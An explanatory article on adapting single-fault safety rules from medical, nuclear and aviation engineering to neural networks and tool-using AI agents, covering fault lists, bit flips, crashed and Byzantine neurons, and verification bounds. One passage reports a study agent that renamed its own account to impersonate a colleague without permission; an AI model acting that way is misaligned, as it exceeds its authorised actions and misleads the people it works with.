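# What single-fault safety could mean for learned models and AI agents

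## What "safe under any single fault" means in hardware

Single-fault safety is the design requirement that equipment that can injure people must not expose anyone to an unacceptable risk if any one part breaks. Makers of medical devices, nuclear reactors and aircraft work under some version of it. The requirement was developed for parts that engineers can list and test one by one, such as wires, valves, sensors and pumps. Whether it makes sense for neural networks, or for AI agents that act through software tools, depends on how many of its hardware assumptions hold for them.

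### Fault, error and failure

An infusion pump is a bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. If a transistor in its motor controller shorts, the short is the fault, or the cause of the trouble. The motor line then carries current even though the program has commanded it off, and this wrong internal state is the error. The failure is the wrong behaviour visible from outside the machine, which here is the patient receiving too much of the drug. A fault may cause no error, because the transistor may be in a circuit the pump is not using, and an error may cause no failure, because another circuit may cut the motor. Most protective design tries to keep faults from causing errors or errors from causing failures.

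Regulators do not all use these words the same way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed definitions in the Federal Register under which an "error" is a mistake by a crew member, a mechanic or a designer, and a "failure" is an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended. Nuclear regulators also write "single failure" where a medical engineer would write "single fault". The words differ mostly in viewpoint, since the failure of a transistor is a fault in the controller, and the failure of the controller is a fault in the pump. Having a specification matters more than the choice of word. The glossary of GlobalSpec's *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* defines failure as the end of an item's ability to perform its specified function, and adds the remark "Meaningless without performance spec".

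### The rule in three industries

The rule for medical equipment is in *Medical electrical equipment* (2005), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that engineers call IEC 60601-1. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, quotes its definition of a single fault safe device as one that stays "free of unacceptable risk" throughout the working life its maker expects, even in a single fault condition. Such a condition exists when one means of reducing a risk is defective, or when one abnormal condition is present. The maker must simulate, physically or on paper, every such condition that could lead to a hazardous situation. IEC explained in a 2021 interpretation sheet that the one failed item may be a single part such as a resistor, a subassembly such as a power supply, or a whole unit with its own function, such as a monitoring unit. For the larger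 units, the maker must take care to find the worst case.

The word "unacceptable" matters here because a device can comply even if a single fault can burn somebody, provided that this happens rarely enough. In an earlier sheet, IEC worked through an imaginary device whose casing could overheat if certain parts failed. Together those parts fail 60 times per billion hours. IEC supposed that in one case out of three, nobody switches the device off at once and the hot surface burns the operator. That makes 20 burns per billion hours, or roughly 0.0002 per year of use. The imaginary manufacturer accepts anything below 0.0003, so the device passes.

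Reactor regulators ask whether a system needed in an emergency, such as one that cools the core, can still do its job after losing one component. Appendix A to Part 50 of the US federal nuclear regulations (eCFR, current version) defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. Several failures that follow from one occurrence count as one. The system must keep its safety function if an active component such as a pump fails while the passive ones work, and also if a passive component such as a pipe fails while the active ones work. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor rules in September 2026, but does not list the definition of a single failure among the changes.

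The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a very similar criterion, which Bašić and Vrbanić (2016) describe in *International Context Regarding Application Of Single Failure Criterion (SCF) For New Reactors*. The agency counts spurious action as a failure, so a valve can fail by opening without a command as well as by not opening when it should. Western European regulators go further and have analysts assume the worst single failure, at "the most unfavourable time and configuration".

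Aviation rules use probability more openly. According to the history in FAA's *AMC 25 901C* (2022), European authorities issued advice in 1976 on how to show that the worse a failure condition is, the less probable it is. The most severe condition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* is catastrophic, which means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Single failures are treated more strictly than this scale would suggest. In *CS-25 Amendment 24*, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) rewrote the list of failures that designers of flight controls must consider. The list used to cover any single failure "not shown to be extremely improbable", but it now covers any single failure, with jammed controls in a separate paragraph. A manufacturer can no longer dismiss the failure of a single part by calculating that it is extremely improbable, though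 it can still make that argument for combinations of failures.

### What the rule relies on

All three versions need a finite list of independent faults, detection of the first fault before a second occurs, and a safe state for the equipment to enter.

"Any single fault" always means any fault on a list, and somebody chose what to leave off that list. IEC leaves out components "with high-integrity characteristics", which are dependable enough for the designer to assume they won't fail. The IAEA lets a designer leave out a passive component after justifying, with high confidence, that it is very unlikely to fail and that the emergency itself would not affect it. The list for a resistor is short: it can break the circuit, short it or drift in value. Other faults are hard to list. The Johner Institute advises manufacturers to treat a fault as the normal condition if it is likely, if nobody can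 detect it, or if nobody can estimate its probability. This is a severe demand, because the device must then be safe with both that fault and one more.

The Safety and Reliability Society's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* defines failures as independent if the probability that all of them happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose that each of two protective channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an emergency. If they fail independently, both will fail in about one emergency in a million. If instead 1 percent of each channel's failures come from an event that disables both, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in a million, almost all of it due to the shared cause.

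In a common-cause failure, several components fail together for one reason. Bašić and Vrbanić name fire, flood and human intervention as typical causes in a nuclear plant, and the Johner Institute's example is someone pouring water over a medical device. In a consequential failure, one failure causes another, as when a burst pipe floods the pump next to it. Both kinds count as one fault under the rule, so a designer cannot treat the second broken part as a separate fault. The term "common-mode failure" describes several items failing in the same way, but sources disagree on whether the failures must share a cause. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary, includes a single event or cause in the definition. ISO/TR 12489, which IADC's *Random Failure* quotes in a lexicon for the drilling industry, allows different causes.

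Common-cause failures are rare, which makes them hard to study at any one plant. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an international effort to share data on them, and notes that these failures can significantly affect the availability of reactors' safety systems.

Redundant channels are least independent when the fault lies in the design. A random fault arises by chance in hardware, such as when a capacitor dries out with age. A systematic fault is present from the start because of a mistake in the specification, design or program. ISO/TR 12489 states that a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 when the conditions for it are met. Two identical channels protect well against the dried-out capacitor but not against a programming mistake, because both contain it. The usual remedy is diversity, and the Johner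 Institute lists different processors, compilers, programming languages, software libraries and development teams as ways to achieve it. How much diversity is enough remains unsettled. The introduction to the US reactor criteria in eCFR still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that need further work.

Detection matters because of latent faults, which are present but unnoticed until a second fault occurs. Protective parts are especially prone to them because they are usually idle. For example, a dead smoke alarm looks the same as a working one until there is smoke. *Single Fault Condition* (Intertek, 2011), a note from a testing company, gives the ways in which a medical device can pass. It may rely on one protection with a negligible chance of failing. If it relies on two, either the first fault must be detected before the second protection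 fails, or the second must have a negligible chance of failing during the device's service life. In *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015), a report for the Canadian nuclear regulator, a safety system has to cope with the single failure as well as every failure that analysts can identify but nobody could detect.

Detecting a fault helps little unless the equipment can then enter a harmless state. The simplest such state is "off". If a reactor's safety component fails and nobody can restore it in the permitted time, the reactor has to shut down or enter some other safe state. But a heart-lung machine in use has no such state, and neither does an aeroplane in flight. The infusion pump is also difficult, because its dose must never be too high or too low, according to 24x7, a magazine for hospital technicians. Stopping the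 pump is safe for some drugs, but if the drug is maintaining the patient's blood pressure, stopping may be as dangerous as the fault.

### Why one fault, and when two

The usual argument for considering only single faults is the multiplication above. Across thousands of devices and years of use, single faults are certain to happen, while two independent faults at the same moment are rare. Checking every pair of faults would also take far more work, since a device with 1,000 parts, each of which can fail in one way, has 1,000 single faults and 499,500 pairs.

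Standards require designers to consider more than one fault when the argument for considering only one fails. The IEC requires manufacturers to consider a second independent fault if the first could go unnoticed for the device's whole service life or is so likely that it counts as normal. Aircraft designers must consider every combination of failures that they cannot show to be extremely improbable. In European reactors, the emergency power supply must work through a single failure and a simultaneous loss of grid power.

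Maintenance is another reason. A pump taken apart for maintenance is as unavailable as a broken one, so a plant with one spare has none until the work is done. Regulators commonly limit how long this may last. According to Bašić and Vrbanić, some countries require a further spare for certain functions, a scheme known as n + 2. A plant might install three pumps that can each do the whole job, or four that can each do half, so that it still has enough capacity with one under repair and another failed.

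### The pump, with and without a limiter

Suppose the infusion pump's motor controller gets stuck on. If nothing else can stop the drug, it keeps flowing at full speed. This one fault causes an overdose, so the pump is not single-fault safe, however reliable the controller is in ordinary use.

A flow limiter can be added to the pump. This is a separate sensor on the tube, with its own small circuit, which closes a clamp when the flow exceeds a set maximum. If the controller sticks, the limiter closes the clamp and an alarm alerts a nurse. If the limiter fails while the controller works, the dose stays correct. Neither fault alone causes an overdose, but the failed limiter is a latent fault, because the pump runs exactly as before. The limiter therefore needs to be tested, for instance with a brief simulated overflow once a day.

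To save a few components, the designer then powers the controller and the limiter from one voltage regulator, while the motor draws its current straight from the battery. If the regulator fails and sends too high a voltage to both, the surge shorts the controller's output, so the motor runs. It also destroys the limiter's circuit, so the clamp stays open. One fault can again cause an overdose, even though the drawing still shows two protections and each would pass a test on its own.

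To illustrate the sizes involved with invented numbers, suppose the controller sticks on once per million hours, the limiter fails silently just as often, and the shared regulator fails in this damaging way once per ten million hours. The pump runs continuously for ten years, and staff repair a failed limiter as soon as a test reveals it.

| Design | Chance of an overdose in ten years |
|---|---|
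| No limiter | about 1 in 12 |
| Limiter with its own supply, never tested | about 1 in 280 |
| Limiter with its own supply, tested daily | about 1 in a million |
| Limiter on the shared supply, tested daily | about 1 in 115 |

Sharing the regulator removes nearly all the benefit of the limiter and the daily test, even though the regulator is ten times more reliable than either part it feeds. Giving the limiter its own power supply would fix the design. A clamp that needs current to stay open and springs shut without it might also work, as long as a sudden stop does not harm the patient. Reactor designers face the same problem. The US criteria in eCFR require on-site power supplies, including the batteries, to be independent enough to work through a single failure. Grid power must reach the plant through two physically independent circuits, although these may share a switchyard.

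A limiter can also fail, for example by closing the clamp when nothing is wrong and cutting off a drug that the patient needs. The Johner Institute warns that two channels can even make a device less safe, because more components mean more failures and because the pump cannot determine which of two air-bubble sensors is right when they disagree. A third sensor would allow a majority vote, but it would also add another component that can fail.

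### Terms for models and agents

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one use to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from a particular input. A wrong weight therefore persists across uses until somebody reloads the model, while a wrong activation arises within one calculation.

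Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They produce one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

An agent is a model that acts through tools in a loop. It receives a task, decides what to do, acts, reads the result and decides again. Each round of deciding, acting and reading the result is a step. The action is often a tool call, which is a message in a fixed format that makes other software do something, such as search a database, edit a file or send an email. The software's reply becomes part of the model's input for the next step.

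## How the requirement could be written for a model or an agent

The hardware rule needs little notation because engineers already know how a resistor can fail and what a pump must never do. Neural networks have no agreed lists of faults and forbidden outcomes, so each part of a definition for them must be stated explicitly. The definition below is adapted from the hardware rule and does not come from any standard or paper.

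The requirement can be written using a list of faults F, a set of operating conditions X and a set of hazardous outcomes H. S(f, x) is what the system S does under condition x when fault f is present. S is single-fault safe if S(f, x) is outside H for every f in F and every x in X.

For an image classifier, x is a picture; for a language model, a prompt; and for an agent, a task together with the files, accounts and websites the agent will work on. "What the system does" includes every step before the final answer, since an agent can delete a file and still answer correctly.

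Two published definitions come close to the one above. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) study networks that store each weight as a 4-bit or 8-bit integer. They ask whether the output meets a stated condition for every input in a region and every way of flipping up to n bits in each of up to m stored numbers. When m and n are both 1, this is the definition above with single bit flips as F. They are concerned with attacks, but a condition that holds for every flip on the list also holds when radiation causes the flip.

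In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) gives each weight a permitted range and asks whether the output stays in a safe region for all weights within those ranges. Every weight may be slightly off at once, as in analogue chips, whereas a single-fault requirement would let only one weight be wrong at a time. Wurm leaves open how hard the question is when only one weight is inexact.

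### Which part fails

In a medical device, the failed item can be anything from a resistor to a whole unit. There are more options for a learned system: one bit, one weight, one neuron (a small unit that computes a single activation), one layer of neurons, the whole model, one tool, or one step of an agent.

What counts as a single fault depends partly on the hardware. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) points out that if a network runs on one computer, the computer fails as a whole, and the usual remedy is to run copies on several machines. On chips that give each neuron its own circuit, single neurons and connections can fail separately. A crashed neuron sends zero, while a Byzantine neuron may send any value. Unless that value is capped, no network can tolerate even one Byzantine neuron.

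Choosing a larger unit makes the requirement stronger. If a system stays safe whatever the model outputs, it also stays safe under every bit flip inside the model, and nobody has to list the bits. But then the model can't contribute to safety, so all the protection must come from outside it.

Many connections can share one stored weight. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across an image, so a flipped bit in one stored weight makes it wrong everywhere it is used. Wurm therefore distinguishes parameters from the connections that use them, and Zhang and colleagues also count the copies of a faulty weight as one fault. The US reactor rule likewise counts the consequences of one occurrence as a single failure.

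Steps are the hardest unit to identify. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read failed agent runs and mark the earliest problem that led to each failure. In 88 of these runs, people had already labelled a "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The model marked a point before the decisive step in 37 of the 88. An experimenter who injects a wrong step knows which one it was, but an investigator working backwards from a failure may find two steps that could reasonably be called the fault.

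Whether a bad input counts as a fault depends on what the system S includes. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) warns against confusing fault tolerance with robustness to noisy inputs. A blurred picture is not a fault in the network that receives it. But if S includes the camera, a cracked lens that blurs the picture is a fault inside S.

### How long the fault lasts

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of tool failure. A permanent failure recurs on every call until somebody repairs the cause. A transient failure is brief and goes away without intervention. An intermittent failure comes and goes in bursts.

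The same distinction separates weights from activations. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per trial in three language models. A flip in an activation lasted for one forward pass, which is one run through the network, while a flip in a weight lasted for the whole answer. On HumanEval, a programming test, the models averaged 42.4 percent without faults, 40.2 percent with an activation flip while reading the prompt, and 38.2 percent with a weight flip at that stage.

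In service, a wrong weight stays until the next reload, so X has to cover every input the system receives until then. For activations, timing matters, so F needs separate entries for a flip at the tenth token and the same flip at the hundredth. The damage can also outlast the fault, because a wrong token stays in the model's input for later tokens.

### The same output, or only a harmless one

We could avoid writing H by requiring that a fault change nothing. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (2019) takes roughly this approach and calls a network fault tolerant if its computation with a fault stays close to its computation without one. This is too strict in one way for a language model, because a flip that turns "begin" into "start" is harmless.

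Checking only that the task still succeeds is too lax. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults into simulated robot arms. They wrote each safety requirement as a yes-or-no condition on the recorded run and judged it separately from the task. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task but violated a safety requirement, so a test of task success alone would have passed them. In one of these runs, an arm let go of an object before the receiver was ready.

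For agents, H could be based on the task specification from Wang and colleagues, which has a goal, a set of conditions that must always hold, a set of authorised actions and a budget. They count safe termination, in which the agent stops or hands over to a person as the specification permits, separately from completing the task. H could then contain every run that breaks a required condition or includes an unauthorised action. Missing the goal would put a run in H only if the miss itself hurts someone.

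In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Never getting the code is a failed task, but renaming the account belongs in H because the agent had no permission to change the user directory.

### When the model errs with no fault present

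A hardware designer starts from a device that is safe when nothing is broken. A learned model usually produces some hazardous outputs even with every bit correct, so it fails the definition. If the fault-free model's output on an input x is hazardous and a fault f doesn't change that output, then S(f, x) lies in H. The definition correctly classifies the model as not single-fault safe, but this result gives an engineer no information about the effects of faults.

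A relative version requires only that faults add no new hazard. Whenever S(f, x) lies in H, the fault-free system's behaviour on the same x must lie in H too. This applies the original definition only to the conditions that the fault-free system handles safely. Zhang and colleagues used this restriction. They included only images that their networks classified correctly throughout the chosen region before any flip. For networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, they kept the 55 pairs of network and safety property for which they could prove the property without faults.

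A bad enough model passes the relative version, because if a model is hazardous on every input, no fault can add a hazard. A milder form of this problem appears in Huang and colleagues' results on XCOPA, a multilingual test. Two of the three models they studied scored 53 and 54 percent, close to guessing, and the flips had little measurable effect. They concluded that such results mean little where the fault-free model is weak. The relative version therefore needs to be paired with a separate limit on how often the fault-free system may cause harm.

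It also does not account for severity. A fault that turns a slightly high dose into a lethal one adds no hazard if both doses are already in H. To address this, a designer can write a separate H for each level of severity, much as aviation rules rank failure conditions.

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe output one time and a hazardous one the next. Huang and colleagues turned this randomness off to compare runs. When it is on, the requirement has to change from "no new hazard" to "no higher probability of a hazard".

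### Every fault, most faults, or a small chance of harm

The definition requires every listed fault to be harmless under every condition. Engineers often make one of two weaker claims instead. A coverage claim states what fraction of the listed faults is harmless. A probability claim puts an upper bound on the chance of harm, given how often each fault and each condition occurs. EASA's rule on single failures in flight controls is close to the strict requirement, while IEC's example of the overheating casing relies on a probability.

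Suppose a model's weights fill 10 billion bits, and flipping exactly one of them leads to a hazardous output. Coverage is 99.99999999 percent, but the model fails the strict test. If 10,000 machines run the model, each with one random flip a day and the weights reloaded after each flip, the chance that any of them hits the harmful bit within a year is about 1 in 2,700. With 1,000 harmful bits, coverage is still 99.99999 percent, but the yearly chance rises to about 3 in 10. These odds don't apply if someone can choose which bit to flip, and only the strict claim covers that case.

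Real networks can also have high coverage and still fail the strict test. Zhang and colleagues checked six small networks that recognize handwritten digits for single bit flips, using 20 images per network. In every network, their method proved at least 99.2 percent of the parameters safe on average. Yet in 69 of the 120 combinations of network and image, at least one flip changed the answer. One network failed on all 20 images even though 99.9 percent of its parameters were proved safe.

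Random sampling can support a coverage claim. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) reports tests of a chip design for running neural networks on satellites, using 100,000 simulated single faults in each scenario. With the chip's redundancy switched on, about 0.20 to 0.25 percent of the faults ended in failure. A sample of that size gives a good estimate of the failure rate and can refute a strict claim, but it can hardly establish one. Even if all 100,000 faults had been harmless, the usual statistical bound would put the harmful share below 3 in 100,000 with 95 percent confidence. In the 10-billion-bit model, that would still allow up to 300,000 harmful bits.

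Coverage also depends on which runs are counted. In 55 of the 450 runs in which Iannillo and colleagues had set up tool faults, no fault occurred, in some cases because the agent called no tool. The average task score fell by 60 percent with those runs included and by 67 percent without them. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by checking that each fault took effect before counting the run.

A probability claim needs fault rates, which are hard to get. Iannillo and colleagues built their fault list from 57,240 discussion threads about public tool servers. Of the 14,829 failures they classified, 10,393 were explicit error messages. These figures measure how often people report each kind of failure, which may differ from how often it happens, because people are more likely to report a lasting fault than a brief one.

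*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the probability claim by calling a network (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if the probability that faults increase its loss by ε or more is at most δ. The loss measures how wrong an output is, and the increase is relative to the fault-free network, so this claim is also relative. It covers multiple faults as well as single ones, because the neurons crash independently and several may crash together. If each of 10,000 neurons has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing, one crashes on average, but two or more crash about a quarter of the time.

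The probability in their definition is over inputs as well as faults, so a system can meet the definition with a small δ even if one fault always harms a rare kind of patient. The strict claim would rule out such a fault.

### What goes on the fault list

The length of F determines which of these claims anyone can check. The table lists the five kinds of fault that matter for models and agents.

| What fails | Unit | How long it lasts | Size of the list | Can anyone enumerate it? |
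|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | One bit of one stored number | Until someone reloads the model | Number of weights × bits per weight | Yes, but testing every entry is practical only for small networks |
| Activation | One bit of one computed number | One forward pass | Computed numbers × bits, for every token | For one fixed input, yes; across all inputs, no |
| Input | One pixel, sensor reading, word or document | As long as the system uses the input | About 200,000 for one pixel of a 28 × 28 grey image; no limit for text | Only for small inputs in a fixed format |
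| Tool | One tool's response | One call, a burst of calls, or until repair | A dozen or so kinds, for every tool and call | The kinds, yes; the possible wrong contents, no |
| Step | One decision with its action | One turn, though its effects may stay until someone undoes them | No natural limit | No, only broad categories |

The list of possible weight faults is the most orderly, but it is still far too long to test in full. The models in Huang and colleagues' study have between 3.8 and 8.54 billion parameters of 16 bits each, or 61 to 137 billion possible single flips. Their smallest model took about 0.9 seconds to process one short prompt with an injected fault, so trying every flip on that prompt would take some 1,700 years on one processor. Huang and colleagues instead sampled ten random places per input for each setting. Even for ResNet8, a small image network, a standard sampling method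 needed 753,050 injections into the weights and more than 14 hours, according to *TreeFI* (2026). The *TreeFI* method cut this to 79,426 injections and an hour and a half by choosing samples according to the stored values.

Tool faults can be sorted into a short list of kinds, though the number varies by author. Iannillo and colleagues use six: a small mistake, a wrong value, a malformed reply, an error message, a delay and no reply at all. *AgentCheck* (2026) has twelve, grouped into tool execution, data quality and security. A wrong value is a single entry on such a list, but it covers every false value a database could return, so testing an agent with one wrong price does not test it against the others.

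### The pump with a learned dosing model

Suppose a small neural network now controls the infusion pump. Every minute it reads the patient's blood pressure and sets the rate of a drug that raises it. The motor controller follows the network's command. The flow limiter, on its own power supply, is set to 20 millilitres an hour. (All the numbers are invented.)

Let F contain one flipped bit in a weight, one wrong activation, a stuck blood pressure reading, a motor controller that is stuck on, and a limiter that has failed. X covers every patient for whom the pump is approved. At first, H contains only a flow that stays above 20 millilitres an hour for more than a few seconds.

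A flipped weight can't put the pump into this H, whatever the network commands, because the limiter closes the clamp. The designer can therefore treat the network as a Byzantine component without examining its bits. The limiter handles the stuck reading and the stuck controller the same way.

A failed limiter is a bigger problem here than in the pump without a network. Suppose that for some unusual patient the fault-free network commands 25 millilitres an hour. This does no harm while the limiter works, but if the limiter fails, the patient gets an overdose from a single fault. This violates even the relative version of the requirement, because the fault-free system includes a working limiter and was safe for this patient. The designer must either show that the network never commands more than 20 millilitres an hour for any patient in X, or treat bad commands as part of normal operation and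 add a second limiter.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyses a similar arrangement for self-driving vehicles, in which a verified safety layer overrides a learned one. The basic guarantee rests on the assumption that the safety layer never produces faults. A pump designer could assume the same only by classing the limiter as a high-integrity component. If the safety layer also uses information from the learned layer, its designers have to drop this assumption. The guarantee still holds if that information comes from functions independent of the one the safety layer guards. A limiter that took its maximum from the network's estimate of the right dose would break this condition, because one wrong estimate could raise both the dose and the limit.

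H is also still too narrow. A patient who needs 5 millilitres an hour may come to harm at 15, or at zero, and the limiter doesn't react to either rate. Once H includes these outcomes, the individual bits matter again. Suppose the network has a million weights of 8 bits, and 20 of the 8 million possible flips cause such a dose for some patient. The pump then fails the strict test, even though its coverage is 99.99975 percent. If a random flip strikes each pump's weights once in ten years, a harmful one occurs about once in 4 million pump-years. Even if every harmful flip injured someone, the injury rate would be far below the 0.0003 injuries a year that IEC's imaginary manufacturer accepted.

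A flip that changes no dose stays in memory as a latent fault, and the next flip adds to it, but that estimate treats each flip as if it struck a fresh copy of the weights. The pump could check its weights once a day against a checksum, a short number computed from the original weights that no longer matches after a flip. This would test the weights for latent faults, as the daily simulated overflow tests the limiter.

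## What can be proved about one failed neuron or one flipped bit

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every fault on a list and every input in a range at once. Existing proofs for failed neurons apply to networks of any size, but their bounds are often too loose to be useful. Proofs for flipped bits are exact but work only for small networks.

### Crashed neurons in a single layer

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui begin with a network with one layer of neurons. Each neuron produces an activation between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each activation by that neuron's output weight and adds the results to produce its output, which approximates some target, such as the right dose for a given blood pressure. Let ε be the largest error acceptable in the application and ε′ the largest error the network makes when nothing is broken. The margin for faults is then ε − ε′.

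A crashed neuron sends 0, so the output loses that neuron's contribution. Because an activation is at most 1, the loss is at most w, the size of the largest output weight. If n neurons crash, the output moves by at most n × w and the total error is at most ε′ + nw. This stays within ε as long as

n ≤ (ε − ε′) / w.

Suppose ε is 0.10 and ε′ is 0.04, which leaves a margin of 0.06. If w is 0.02, any three neurons can crash and the output will stay within ε of the target. If w is 0.07, a single crash might add 0.07 to the error, which exceeds the margin, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network tolerates even one. Let F contain every single-neuron crash and H every output more than ε from the target. The network with w = 0.02 is then single-fault safe, but the theorem doesn't prove this for the network with w = 0.07.

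No tighter bound follows from these three numbers alone. An error that large occurs only when the neurons with the largest weights crash on an input where their activations are near 1 and the network is already wrong by 0.04 in the direction that the crash pushes the output. A particular network may have no such input. The second network could survive the crash of any one neuron if, for example, only one neuron has a weight of 0.07 and its activation never exceeds 0.5.

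A designer can also lower w without changing what the network computes, by replacing each neuron with two identical copies, each with half the output weight. In the second network, this lowers w to 0.035, and the network then tolerates the crash of any one neuron. With four copies, w falls to 0.0175 and the network tolerates three crashes. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui note that all such tolerance comes from spare neurons. A network with the fewest neurons that can reach the required accuracy tolerates no crash, because any neuron it could lose would have been unnecessary.

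### Neurons that send arbitrary values

No network tolerates even one Byzantine neuron if signals can be arbitrarily large. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove this by considering a faulty neuron in the last layer whose output weight w is not zero. For some input, let T be the correct answer and R the combined contribution of all the other neurons. If the faulty neuron sends v, the output is R + wv. Setting v to (T − R + 2ε)/w makes the output T + 2ε, so the error is twice the permitted ε. Such a v exists however many neurons the network has and however small w is.

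One flipped bit can produce a very large wrong value. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 32-bit floating-point number that changes from 0.078125 to 1.25 × 2^124, or about 2.7 × 10^37.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assume that no connection can carry a value larger than C in size. They take this from biology, where a synapse can pass only a limited charge, but a chip designer could get the same effect by clipping each activation. In the worst case, a neuron that should send 1 sends −C instead, which moves the output by w(C + 1). The paper's formula has C in place of C + 1 because the proof bounds the value sent without accounting for the value it replaces. When C is 1 and negative values are possible, the paper's bound is too small by a factor of two.

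With w at 0.02 and a margin of 0.06, the network tolerates one Byzantine neuron if C is at most 2. If the clipping keeps every signal between 0 and 1, a Byzantine neuron can do no more harm than a crashed one, and the network again tolerates three. The clipping circuit protects the network as the flow limiter protects the pump's patient, and a broken clipping circuit would likewise be a latent fault.

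### How the bound grows with depth

In a deeper network, one wrong activation changes many later ones. Let K be the steepest slope of the function that each neuron applies to the sum of its inputs. For the standard sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, K is 1/4. If one neuron is wrong by c, each neuron in the next layer receives a sum that is off by at most w × c, where w is now the largest weight into that layer. Its activation is off by at most K × w × c. All N neurons in that layer pass on errors of up to this size, and in the worst case the errors add up, so each further layer can multiply the error by K × N × w.

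Number the layers 1 to L, and write N(i) for the number of neurons in layer i and w(i) for the largest weight into it. One faulty neuron in layer l then moves the output by at most

c × [K N(l+1) w(l+1)] × … × [K N(L) w(L)] × w(L+1),

where w(L+1) is the largest output weight. The general formula adds up such terms for faults in several layers. It also subtracts the faulty neurons from each N, since only the correct ones pass errors on in this way.

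The paper gives the general formula in two forms. In the main text, the product over layers stops at L and the output weight is a separate factor, while in the proofs the product runs to L + 1 with no separate factor. The two forms agree because the paper treats the output as an extra layer with one neuron that never fails, so the additional term is 1 × w(L+1).

Suppose a network has ten layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, no weight between layers exceeds 0.1, and no output weight exceeds 0.02. Each layer can multiply an error by up to 2.5. An error from a crash in the first layer passes through nine more layers, which can multiply it by about 3,800. Multiplying by the output weight of 0.02 gives a bound of about 76 on the change in the output. But the output is a sum of 100 activations between 0 and 1, each with a weight of at most 0.02, so no fault in these layers can change it by more than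 2. The theorem's bound is therefore correct but uninformative. With 1,000 neurons per layer and the same weights, the bound exceeds 70 billion.

Depth alone doesn't cause this. If no weight between layers exceeds 0.02 in the 100-neuron version, each layer halves the error and the bound is about 0.00004. However, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui expect networks with small weights and gentle slopes to need more neurons and longer training, because each neuron distinguishes less sharply between inputs.

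The bound is loose because it assumes that every weight is as large as the largest, every neuron is at its steepest slope, and no errors cancel. The same two researchers soon called it too pessimistic for typical cases. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) uses average weights in the formula instead, which estimates the usual damage but no longer bounds the worst case. Its motivating example is a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose any 50, which gives about 2 × 10^40 combinations to test. A single-fault requirement would mean testing only 150 crashes on such a chip, so the difficulty is the number of inputs to test for each crash.

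El-Mhamdi and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on random crashes, compare two simple networks to show why the average effect of a crash can mislead. One outputs the mean of n neurons, and the other copies the first neuron. If n is 1,000 and every neuron sends 1, a random crash lowers the output by 0.001 on average in both. Every crash in the first network has exactly that effect, while in the second, 999 of the 1,000 possible crashes change nothing and the other reduces the output from 1 to 0. Their theorem gives conditions under which a network behaves more like the first, including rare crashes, wide layers and neighbouring neurons that compute similar things, but the guarantee is still only probabilistic.

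Another approach is to build networks that cannot amplify changes much. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such networks, explains how they give a guarantee about input changes from a single forward pass. A wrong activation is a changed input to the layers after it, so if none of those layers can enlarge a change, the output moves by no more than the activation did. A flipped weight is harder to handle because it also changes how much its own layer amplifies. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest weight change that can break a network's robustness.

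### Checking every flip in a small network

Zhang and colleagues' tool, BFAVerifier, gets much more precise results by using the network's actual weights. In their example, flipping one bit changes an 8-bit weight from 85 to −43. In the usual binary format for signed integers, the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 85 is 64 + 16 + 4 + 1, so switching on the top bit gives −43. Flipping one of the other seven bits instead gives 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 or 117.

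The tool allows this weight to be any number between 21 and 117, or −43. It also allows the input to be anything within a region, such as all versions of a picture in which each pixel is up to a few shades lighter or darker. It then calculates lower and upper limits for every activation, layer by layer. If these limits show that the correct answer always gets the highest score, flipping any one bit of that weight cannot change the answer for any input in the region.

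This range analysis never clears a harmful flip, but its limits are loose, so it may fail to clear a harmless one. When it can't clear a flip, the tool splits the range of weight values in two and tries each part, down to single values if necessary. It sends any weights still in doubt to an exact solver, using a yes-or-no variable for each value that a flip could produce. Given enough time, the solver either finds a flip and an input that together change the answer or proves that no such pair exists.

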